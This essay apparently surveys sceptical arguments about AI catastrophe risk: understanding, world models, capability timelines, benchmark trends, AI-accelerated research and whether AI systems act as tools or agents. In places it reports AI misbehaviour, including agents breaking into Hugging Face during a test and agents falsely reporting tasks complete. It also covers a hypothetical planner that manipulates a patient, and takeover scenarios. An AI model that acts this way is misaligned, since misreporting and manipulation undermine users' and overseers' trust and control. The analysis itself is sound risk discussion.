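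Searle's 1980 Chinese room argument concerned understanding and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, does not directly support his later claims about consciousness. One could hold that a program might understand Chinese without feeling anything. Even if Searle is right about consciousness, he has ruled out only malice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015) that Bostrom instead fears a system that is very good at planning and at testing predictions, and that comes to treat people as resources or competitors without needing to hate them.

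The claim that AI has no mind still appears in the press. A columnist for TechCentral.ie, writing about Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, argues that AI cannot decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind, no memory and no mental model of the world. The same column discusses the July 2026 break-in, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The columnist calls it "extremely bad" and blames weak computer security. Weak security may well be the cause, but if AI has no mind, as the columnist argues, then the agents did not need one to break in.

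In a response to Brooks that MIRI quotes, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that the main concern is simply the ability to make high-quality decisions. Suppose the results of a decision depend on *n* variables, and the objective people have given the machine mentions only *k* of them. Nothing in the objective keeps the other variables at sensible values, and the machine will often push them to extremes if that improves the objective even slightly. Whether or not it is conscious, a program that schedules lorries to minimise delivery time and fuel will send them all out at three in the morning, when the roads are empty, unless its objective also accounts for the drivers' sleep.

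Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, says that a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely are enough "to assure catastrophe". This is too strong, because people will correct a bad result if the machine controls nothing important or is easy to switch off. But Russell is right that the argument does not depend on the machine having experiences. It depends on the machine's competence, and sceptics' best answer is to challenge that part of the argument.

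### When the situation is new

Understanding may matter because a system that knows why a plan works can repair it when circumstances change. A system that has only learned which actions tended to succeed in the past has little to go on in an unfamiliar situation. Seizing control of a society would be an extremely unfamiliar task. It would take many steps, and the people trying to prevent it would not behave as they had in the training data.

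Even small error rates make a long plan likely to fail if nobody corrects the errors. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 37 per cent chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. At 95 per cent per step, the chance is below 1 per cent. These figures understate the chances of an agent that notices and fixes its mistakes, as people constantly do, but agents do not do this reliably. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Shapira and colleagues, published in 2026, in which agents reported that they had finished tasks when the state of the computer showed that they had not. Van Duijn and colleagues add that developers can build in checks after each action, so the whole system may not have this weakness even if the model does.

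In 2022 Russell himself called the understanding shown by language systems brittle and "often parrot-like", and listed making decisions over long timescales among the problems that still needed a conceptual breakthrough. He and Brooks largely agreed about what the machines of the time could do, but disagreed about whether to prepare for better ones.

This is a much better argument than Schank's because it explains how a lack of understanding would protect people. It also makes that protection depend on how systems cope with unfamiliar situations, which researchers can measure and engineers are trying to improve. If a system copes well, a sceptic can still deny that it really understands those situations, but its lack of understanding would no longer protect anyone.

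### Schank's ten questions

Schank proposed his own test in 2017, which appeared in FinTech Futures' *Ten questions for, and about, AI*. He wrote that any person could easily answer the test's questions and that no computer could answer them well, though he did not say that no computer ever would. Some of the questions test what a system can do, and others are about the life of whoever is answering.

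| Question, shortened | What Schank thought it required | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| What would you first ask Bob Dylan? | Curiosity | A life of one's own |
| You invite a friend to dinner, but he has just ordered pizza. What will he eat, and with what? Why won't he change his plans? | Knowledge of daily life | Behaviour |
| I may drive from Florida to New York next week. What do you think? | Knowing the asker, and why people ask such things | Behaviour |
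| Whom do you love more: your parents, your spouse or your dog? | Curiosity about other people's feelings | A life of one's own |
| What did I advise a boy who wants to leave school and learn car repair? | Knowing Schank's opinions | Behaviour |
| Can IBM's Watson help me make smarter decisions? | Knowing that decisions involve goals and consequences | Behaviour |
| What would you ask Stephen King if you wanted to write a novel? | Having something to say | Mostly a life of one's own |
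| Is there anything else I need to know? | Knowing whom one is talking to | Behaviour |
| How can I grow my business? | Cases from one's own experience | Behaviour, with a personal element |
| Does what I am writing make sense? | Opinions to compare it with | Behaviour, with a personal element |

A current chatbot can answer the question about the pizza, which openly calls for ordinary inferences about what someone intends. Van Duijn and colleagues conclude that language models now match people on static tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. In these tests, the model reads a short story and answers questions. Language models have made real progress on such inferences since 2017.

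A model's correct answers to Schank's questions are weaker evidence of understanding than they look. The questions and his comments on them have been in print for years, so a model may have learned the answers. In another classic test, a character puts something in a box, somebody moves it while she is away, and the question is where she will look. When researchers alter the story so that her belief is true, models sometimes still answer as if it were false, because the story resembles the familiar puzzle. A better test of Schank's questions would change the details of the story, for instance by having the friend order the pizza for his children, and see whether the model's answer changes too.

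The question about driving to New York is harder because the asker never says what he has in mind. According to van Duijn and colleagues, models often have the relevant information about another person's beliefs but fail to use it when they choose what to do. They do better when first prompted to consider what the other person is thinking. A chatbot can give a reasonable answer about icy roads, old cars and places to stay, or ask why the person wants to know. Schank admitted that the question is hard for anyone who does not know the asker, so this would be a fair answer from a stranger. It is much less certain that a system with notes on the asker would bring up his new car without a hint.

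A chatbot can also give business advice, and it has far more cases to draw on than any consultant. But those cases are other people's, and Schank thought that good advisers tell stories about their own. A chatbot can also say whether a text makes sense, summarise the argument and raise a sensible objection. Schank, however, wanted a system to compare the text with beliefs it already held, and a good objection does not prove that the chatbot has any beliefs.

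Any chatbot can suggest an interesting question for Dylan, but Schank would reply that the chatbot does not want to know the answer. Its output also can't show whether it loves anyone, since the training text is full of people talking about love. Some researchers have tried to check models' statements about themselves against what happens inside the models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who took the internal pattern associated with writing in capital letters, added it to a model's processing of an unrelated question, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model's answer described an overly intense, loud concept. Other experiments found no such access to internal states, and van Duijn and colleagues judge that if the ability exists, it is narrow and unreliable.

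How a machine does on the Dylan and dog examples has little bearing on whether it is dangerous. A program doesn't need to be curious about songwriters to empty a bank account. The example of the drive to New York matters much more, because an agent that can tell what people want and expect is better placed to deceive them.

### Models of the world

Schank thought that judging whether a text makes sense would take "a complete model of the world". Researchers use the term "world model" more modestly. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, defines it as an internal simulator that a system can use to predict what will happen next and what would happen if things were different. If language models had no such simulator, that would be a reason to expect them to fail in new situations.

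There is good evidence that language models have something like a model of the world. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews studies that found the state of a game board, and the coordinates of places on the Earth, encoded inside networks that had learned only from sequences of text or moves. Other experiments, summarised by van Duijn and colleagues, found that models represent what a character believes separately from what is true, and that these representations can affect the models' answers. These findings count against the claim by Bender, Gebru and colleagues that the output rests on no model of the world. They are weaker evidence against the claim that it rests on no model of the reader, because following what a fictional character believes is different from keeping track of the user. Bender, Gebru and colleagues'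 argument from training data is also weaker than it was, because developers now train chatbots on people's reactions to their answers as well as on text.

*From Word to World* (2025) provides the strongest recent result on this side. It trained language models to predict the next state of a text-based environment after each action. With enough suitable training, the models kept a coherent picture of the environment over long sequences, and agents that used them made safer decisions and learned more efficiently. The benefits depended heavily on the environment's complexity and on how much of the relevant behaviour the training covered.

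In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planets' orbits as well as Kepler did has also discovered the law of gravity, as Newton did. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. Then they gave it a small amount of data about the forces on the planets and had it predict the rest. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and the law changed when they used a different sample of solar systems, so the network had apparently learned rules of thumb rather than Newton's law.

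Their method also works for the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The researchers repeatedly attach an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, to each position, show the network a few examples, and see how it labels the rest. They then calculate two probabilities:

- the probability that it gives the same label to two sequences that lead to the same position
- the probability that it gives different labels to two sequences that lead to different positions

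A network that bases its answers on board positions should score well on both measures, whereas one that labels everything 0 gets full marks on the first and none on the second. The Othello networks tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves, which is enough to play legally but is not the same as keeping track of the board.

The orbit network had learned only about orbits, so a chatbot trained on physics textbooks might do better. But general-purpose models also struggle. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) cites a test called ENACT, in which leading models did little better than chance at reasoning several steps ahead about a physical setting, while people were highly accurate. In *World Agent* (2026), eight models had to keep a simulated world running as events unfolded. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model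 was worst at checking which events had caused which.

None of this addresses Trehub's point of view. *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) discusses work by Taniguchi and colleagues, who distinguish between a model of the world that an agent builds through its own senses and movements, and a structured body of knowledge that belongs to no one in particular. They think language models lack the first and appear to have the second. Trehub could accept all of that without learning how much such a system can do.

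The results for and against are more compatible than they seem. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that models predict an environment far better after training on it than from a description alone, and calls this one of the most consistent findings in the field. This supports the sceptics' view that competence breaks down in new situations, but it also means that a situation may stop being new once developers train models on it. They can do this easily for computer networks, where an agent acts by typing commands and can practise on copies. It is much harder to train a model to deal with a society that is fighting back, because there is no copy of the society to practise on.

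## Whether human-level AI is decades away

Developers can often remove a weakness in a model by training on it, so a sceptic who relies on the weaknesses of current AI has to say how long they will last. Many sceptics say they will last for decades, because current methods lack something essential and nobody yet knows how to supply it. They conclude that systems able to cause a catastrophe will not arrive soon enough to worry about. These sceptics dispute premise 1, the claim that AI systems will match people at planning and research within decades, but they disagree about what is missing.

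### What current methods may lack

Gary Marcus (2015), in *Machines Won't Be Thinking Anytime Soon*, saw no obstacle in principle to thinking machines, but he doubted they would come soon because AI systems needed so much data. One system of the time had learned to detect cats seen from the front after processing ten million frames of internet video, whereas a child needs to see only a few cats. Marcus inferred that evolution has given people powerful priors, or built-in assumptions, that let them make sense of the world from very little evidence. Because bigger computers and more data do not reveal what those assumptions are, he bet that AI would not arrive until scientists understood what evolution had done.

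Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks AI systems cannot reach human-level intelligence by learning from text alone. He often points out that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text, and that most of what the child learns about objects and movement is never written down. He also argues that a language model only produces one word after another, whereas planning requires a system to predict the results of different actions and choose the sequence that reaches its goal. LeCun wants to train systems on video until they can make such predictions. In September 2026 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

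Part of this is out of date. Developers now train models to write out and compare several approaches before they answer, which is a form of planning, though an unreliable one. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, but it matters most for robots. Premise 1 requires only planning and research, and a system could match people at research in mathematics or software without knowing how to load a dishwasher.

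Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, estimates that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as a system that matches people at most intellectual tasks, is about a decade away. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents do not keep learning from their work as an employee does, and cannot yet use a computer reliably. He regards these as solvable engineering problems. He bases his estimate on his experience of how long such problems take, especially at Tesla, where a self-driving car that works in a demonstration is still years away from being a product. Karpathy says that each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90 per cent to 99 and then to 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before. Sceptics often quote him, but a decade is much too short to support the claim that the danger is a generation away.

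Another argument is that returns from scaling are slowing, which could delay human-level AI whether or not current models lack a particular component. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that a model's error in predicting text falls as a power of the computation used to train it, with an exponent of about 0.05, so halving the error takes about a million times as much computation. The supply of text is also limited. In Patel's *Will scaling work*, a debate between an invented believer and an invented sceptic, the sceptic warns that good training text will run out within a year. The blog post *Gary Marcus vindicated on the limits of scaling?* (November 2024) cites Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had acknowledged that the industry was debating those limits. Live Science's *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god*, a sceptical essay from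 September 2026, makes an economic version of the argument. It predicts that the largest models will prove too expensive for what they do, and that funding may collapse as it did in the 1970s and early 1990s.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only to making the same kind of model bigger, and Marcus may have been right that this approach was reaching its limits. Developers also began to train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, and to let them work longer on each question. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one capabilities index, found that the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before.

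The psychologist Steven Pinker questions whether "human-level AI" is defined clearly enough for anyone to predict when it will arrive. In an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) published as *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, Pinker defined intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment. He argued that there are therefore as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that engineers will build "better and better gadgets" instead of a general mind. Aaronson replied that a simulation of Einstein running a thousand times faster would clearly deserve to be called superintelligent. Pinker answered that Einstein was wrong about a good deal of physics and politics, and that thinking faster would not make experiments run faster.

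Premise 1 does not require a general mind, since it names two abilities. But if abilities were as separate as Pinker suggests, we could infer little about the others from progress on one. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who replied to Pinker in the autumn of 2026, cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' test scores. Models that are better at trivia also tend to be better at grammar and programming. This is good evidence against complete separation, though it covers only abilities for which tests exist.

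### Scores that moved

Several tests were meant to measure what sceptics said was missing, and the scores have risen quickly.

| Test | What the system has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer the rule behind a puzzle of coloured grids from a few examples | Low single figures, early 2025 | 77.1%, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn to play an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5%, March 2026 | 62.7%, September 2026 |
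| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5%, July 2025 | 97.6%, September 2026, on a corrected set |
| METR's 50% time horizon | Complete computing tasks of increasing length | 3.5 minutes, for a model released in March 2023 | At least 16 hours, for a model tested in March 2026 |

The two ARC tests are directly relevant to Marcus's argument because they reward learning from very little data. People can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game (ARC Prize Foundation, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A score can therefore depend heavily on the software around a model, which is a reason to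 distrust comparisons between companies. But this gives sceptics little support, since anyone who deploys an agent can give it helpful software too. A better objection is that developers know what ARC puzzles look like and can train on similar ones, so a high score may reflect practice as well as a general ability to learn.

FrontierMath Tier 4 contains problems that take specialists a long time and have definite answers a computer can check. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and issued a corrected set in June 2026. Tier 4 of that set has 43 problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that Astra solved 42 of them and later the remaining one, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Tier 4 can no longer distinguish a very good system from a better one. It also does not measure whether a system can choose a worthwhile problem, which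 is a large part of research.

More recent claims go beyond examinations. *AI #196*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's weekly newsletter, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so the obvious place for a mistake is in how the theorem was stated. If mathematicians confirm the result, it would refute the claim that such systems only repeat what they have read, though it would still be a success in the field where answers are easiest to check.

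METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to ordinary work. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and sees which ones a model can complete. It then fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 16 hours, only that it has an even chance on a task that would take a person that long. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though a later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Other readings give about four months.

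METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described METR's latest tests of abilities useful for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". A test that has run out of hard tasks cannot show whether progress is slowing down or speeding up.

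### Slower in practice

The 50 per cent bar makes models look more useful than they are, because a worker who fails at half of what he attempts will not keep his job for long. According to the formula, if β is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about four hours, and 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of less than ten minutes.

But the same formula also limits the delay. With β at 1, the tasks a model completes 99 per cent of the time are 99 times shorter than those it completes half the time, a gap of between six and seven doublings. If horizons keep doubling every four months and the curve keeps its shape, models will complete tasks of any given length 99 per cent of the time a little over two years after they complete them half the time. Either assumption could be wrong, and a sceptic can reject the trend, but anyone who accepts it can't use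 the difference between 50 and 99 per cent to justify a delay of decades.

Evidence from software firms is less favourable to fast progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Somebody still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. Users also notice faults that tests miss. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, matches Anthropic's most powerful new model on Epoch's index. In *AI #197*, he concludes that it is more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways, and he mostly uses another model.

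Evidence of a slowdown matters most in AI research itself, because AI that speeds up research makes every later advance come sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace. For a few weeks, this was the best evidence that AI's help with programming had not led to much faster progress.

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of tests, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed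 about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so as not to help other developers go faster. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up research. He noted METR's finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models by itself.

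Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help the researchers must be getting. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms. If each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra's range is two to three times. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from experiments, which also need computers. She uses a standard economic model in which the two matter equally, so output rises with the square root of the work. Doubling the output then takes four times the work, and tripling it takes nine. Because new ideas get harder to find, she settles on roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff guessed twelve times in informal polls, which Infobae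 says METR treated as very weak evidence.

Cotra considers the report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years, because the speed-up might lead to further speed-ups. Her own calculation also supports a more sceptical reading. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive but only doubles the pace of progress, experiments are already holding them back, much as Pinker said in 2022. How much further the pace can rise depends on how tight that limit is. METR saw no major obstacle in the next twelve months, though it had changed its mind several times during the assessment and was not confident about this either.

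### Whose forecasts have failed

Sceptics have often pointed to tasks that AI could not do but later managed. In 2015 Marcus observed that no machine could write a passable essay for a first-year composition class or pass an eighth-grade science exam. A program from the Allen Institute for AI did well on the multiple-choice part of such an exam in 2019, and students now submit essays written by chatbots. By 2022 Marcus was collecting the mistakes of GPT-3, an early language model, which could not work out how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and adds another. In Aaronson's exchange, Pinker doubted that larger versions would avoid such mistakes, because they lacked a model of the world. He also remarked, five months before ChatGPT appeared, that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except as a demonstration.

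Alexander recalls that the next model added up the trophies correctly. By his account, Pinker had a new example in 2023, which was that the models of the time could not work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon. Pinker doubted that the models would improve exponentially. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, he acknowledged in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* that he had underestimated how capable language models would become.

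Some of this is less damaging than it looks. Pinker had said "perhaps, though I doubt it", and he separated what engineers could build from whether people think like GPT-3. The trophies still have some bearing on the second question. Marcus and Alexander had also made bets about what AI would do by 2030, and Aaronson noticed that their probabilities differed much less than their rhetoric. Still, the errors are all in the same direction. Alexander concludes that each generation will probably be better than the last, and that nobody has given a good reason to expect progress to stop just below human level. This is fair, but it leaves open how many generations it will take to reach human level.

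Forecasts that human-level AI is near have a much longer history of failure. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In the 1970s Schank predicted that machines would match people within his lifetime, and he was wrong too. In his 2026 essay *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus calls the recent predictions of imminent AGI "widely off the mark" as well.

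The best-known recent example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander wrote with forecasters at the AI Futures Project in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and then the world. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) pointed out in late November that 2027, the year the scenario's authors had considered most likely, was about six weeks away. He also noted that their medians, the dates by which they gave the event an even chance of having happened, were somewhat later. The most likely single year may still be unlikely. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance, and every other year less, still expects 2027 to pass without the event.

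The AI Futures Project compared the events of 2025 with the scenario and found that progress was slower than predicted. On the speed of AI research, however, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's report as placing Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) These findings may both be true, since a company can speed up its research before the results reach its products. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz also asks readers to prepare for a 2029 that looks mostly normal, and says that his side should lose some but not all of its credibility if that happens. This is reasonable for forecasters who gave honest probabilities, but much less so for people who simply announced that the end was near.

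Sceptics have mostly erred by saying that AI could not do particular tasks, which it then learned to do within a few years, while enthusiasts have for decades expected it to match the whole of human ability too soon. What today's models get wrong is therefore a poor guide to what models will get wrong in three years, but a system can overcome many such failures and still be unable to do a person's job.

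### Dates and definitions

Sceptics get some of their best support from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, people with good forecasting records. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires the AI to do better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that surpassed every scientist but was only an average lawyer would not qualify.

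Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, after METR's report Kokotajlo made 2027 his baseline for an intelligence explosion, in which each round of AI improving AI goes faster than the last. The experts' 2050 date is for a different event. An intelligence explosion could begin once AI takes over most of the research at one company, while every law firm in the country still employed people. An intelligence explosion is closer to what premise 1 requires, so 2050 is probably too late for premise 1 even on the experts' own view of progress. The different definitions can't explain all of the 23-year difference, and the rest comes from disagreement about whether the recent speed-up will continue. The experts answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report, and the institute itself says recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially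 underestimating progress.

Even if the experts are right, human-level AI has roughly a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050, which is 24 years away and well within "the coming decades". This estimate is half of the survey's 80 per cent chance of arrival this century, since half of that chance falls before 2050. It is rough because the two medians may belong to different people. A sceptic who cites the survey to show that human-level AI is decades off is also citing a large chance that it arrives in the period he says is safe. Some of that chance falls quite early, since a person whose median is 2050 may easily put a 10 per cent chance on arrival in the next ten years.

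A sceptic who expects human-level AI to arrive late needs a further argument to conclude that the risk is very low. He could argue that there is almost no chance of an early arrival, which requires much more confidence than either side's track record justifies, or that systems well short of human level cannot do great damage. Many sceptics who doubt that AGI is near do not believe the second claim. Marcus fears that governments will use unreliable AI in war and accidentally escalate it, perhaps causing millions of deaths. Live Science considers incomplete systems with narrow objectives the most worrying, if people let them act by themselves and connect them to power grids or hospitals. On this view, the danger depends less on when human-level AI arrives than on how much people allow unfinished systems to do.

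## Whether AI systems are tools or agents

Premise 2 of the argument for catastrophe is that companies, governments or individuals will deploy highly capable systems as agents. Many sceptics answer that AI is only a tool. For example, Daniela Rus, who runs MIT's AI laboratory, tries to reassure people who are afraid of robots. In *Remarks on AI* (2017), she tells them that AI is an incredibly powerful tool but, like other tools, neither good nor bad in itself. This may be true, but it would be just as true of a missile that picks its own target, so it leaves open whether AI systems act by themselves.

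People who call AI a tool may be describing current systems, predicting that buyers will keep preferring tools, or recommending that developers build only tools. These claims need different evidence. If every chatbot began booking flights, the description would be false, but the recommendation might become more urgent.

### Machines without intentions

In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), Rodney Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need an intention to do harm and a good understanding of human goals and behaviour, and that deep learning supplies neither. His example was the Roomba, his former company's robot vacuum cleaner, which he thought had perhaps more volition than any other robot. It runs on a schedule, navigates around furniture that has moved since its last run, and avoids stairs. When it detects the sound of dirt in its suction system, it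 circles over the spot until the noise dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle and has no concept of a house.

Brooks thought it would take spectacular luck for AI to have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years, and that malevolent AI was probably centuries away. In a video reported by The Robot Report, he called all AI systems "very narrow tools". If he was right, people could not lose control to a machine, because no machine would have purposes that conflicted with theirs.

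However, the Roomba is itself an agent, because it adjusts its actions to the furniture and dirt it meets. Nobody worries about it, because it is weak and anyone can pick it up. Brooks's example therefore shows that an agent can be harmless, not that AI systems are not agents. He was also writing about deliberately evil machines, so like Searle he did not address machines that cause damage unintentionally.

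Another of the essay's claims is out of date. Brooks wrote that nobody was really trying to connect an understanding of the world like IBM Watson's to a robot like the Roomba, because the technical difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. In 2025, Google released a version of its Gemini language model for controlling robots, and other language models now operate web browsers and write and run programs.

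### A person between the plan and the act

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) why he would not recommend the institute, which later became MIRI. One of his objections was that the institute took for granted that a very intelligent machine would be an agent.

His model of a safer machine was Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. The software has no reason to trick the driver, Karnofsky argued, because there is no quantity that it is trying to maximise by getting him to obey. He described a tool as a program with two steps:

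1. Calculate which action would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. Show the user this action, its likely effects, and other actions that score well.

An agent has the same first step, but its second step is to carry out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the steps in almost all modern software, and so could choose whether to include the instruction to act. Under his proposal, nothing happens until someone has seen the plan and decided to follow it, which keeps people in control and gives them a chance to find mistakes. He put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent even if the best possible team wrote goals for an all-powerful agent and then switched it on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

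Karnofsky considered several objections. A planning program may need more data, and gathering data is an action, but the program could report what it lacked and its users could decide whether to gather it. A self-improving program could stop after a set number of rounds and leave behind a better tool. People might still build an agent to gain power before their rivals. Karnofsky replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, and that the remedy was security measures to prevent such people from launching agents. That is a fair criticism of the institute, but it means his proposal works only if somebody can enforce it.

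In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a large collection of AI systems that each perform a limited task. The collection includes agents but does not depend on a single powerful one. An excellent translation system might need to know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but it would only turn one text into another and then stop. Nothing about the task would give it a reason to make long-term plans. Developing new services would also be a service, so AI could speed up AI research, even to the point of an intelligence explosion, without any system rewriting itself.

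Drexler argued that people could control AI systems by setting boundaries on them. Engineers can test a stable product before they release it, limit the information and computing power it gets, and have other systems look for faults in its proposals. He also argued that an all-purpose agent would be harder to build than a collection of such products and would offer its owners nothing extra, so they would have little reason to want one. He accepted that people would hand tactical decisions to AI systems because markets and battlefields reward quick reactions. But he expected people to keep strategic decisions, where the stakes are higher, speed matters less, and there is time to evaluate advice.

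Drexler's report offers sceptics little support for the claim that AI is safe. It has a chapter on the "ample risks" of AI services, which could help bad actors or help someone build a dangerous agent. A group of connected services might also begin to behave like an agent that nobody designed. Drexler also says there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents.

### Why a plan may not stay a plan

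Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied to Karnofsky later in 2012. He argued that a machine that only shows people plans is harder to build than its English description makes it sound. Google Maps is given a map and the lengths of the roads, but a planner for any purpose would have to work out what the user wants, predict the effects of almost any action, search among far more plans than it can check, and explain the result. He thought developers would need much the same expertise to get each of these right as to build a safe agent.

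The system's explanation is a particular problem because users may be unable to check it. If the system recommends a DNA sequence and says it will produce a protein that cures cancer, biologists may have to take this on trust. Developers might respond by telling the system to choose the answer that gives the user the most accurate beliefs. Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show what could then happen. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system answers that he will soon die and that nothing can prevent it. The patient then kills himself, which makes the prediction of his death true and ends the disease at no cost, although the system has only displayed a message.

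This would happen only if the system chose its answers partly for their effect on the reader. Drexler proposes scoring a plan by what would happen if the client adopted it, so that making the plan more attractive would not raise its score. This is a good answer in principle, but he admits that competition may favour advisers that produce "perversely appealing messages". Developers already train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer.

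Yudkowsky's reply to the forecast is simpler. Karnofsky had said that practically all software can run as a tool and usually does. Yudkowsky pointed out that cars apply stability control without the driver's approval, factory robots move on their own instead of suggesting movements to workers, and trading programs buy shares in microseconds. People overestimate how much software gives advice because that is the software they see. These examples are strong evidence against the forecast and do not depend on any claim about superintelligence.

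Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* uses Amdahl's law to explain why agents tend to win commercially. The law, which comes from computing, limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If a person's approval takes up a share *h* of the time spent on each decision, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if an analyst takes nine minutes to prepare a decision and a manager takes one minute to approve it, a program that does the analyst's job instantly makes the process ten times as fast. The only way to make it faster still is to remove the manager.

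A person working with an AI system may also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, human players picked from moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing the human, because the rules never change and the program has all the relevant information. In business, though, a manager may know something missing from the program's data, such as that a customer is about to go bankrupt.

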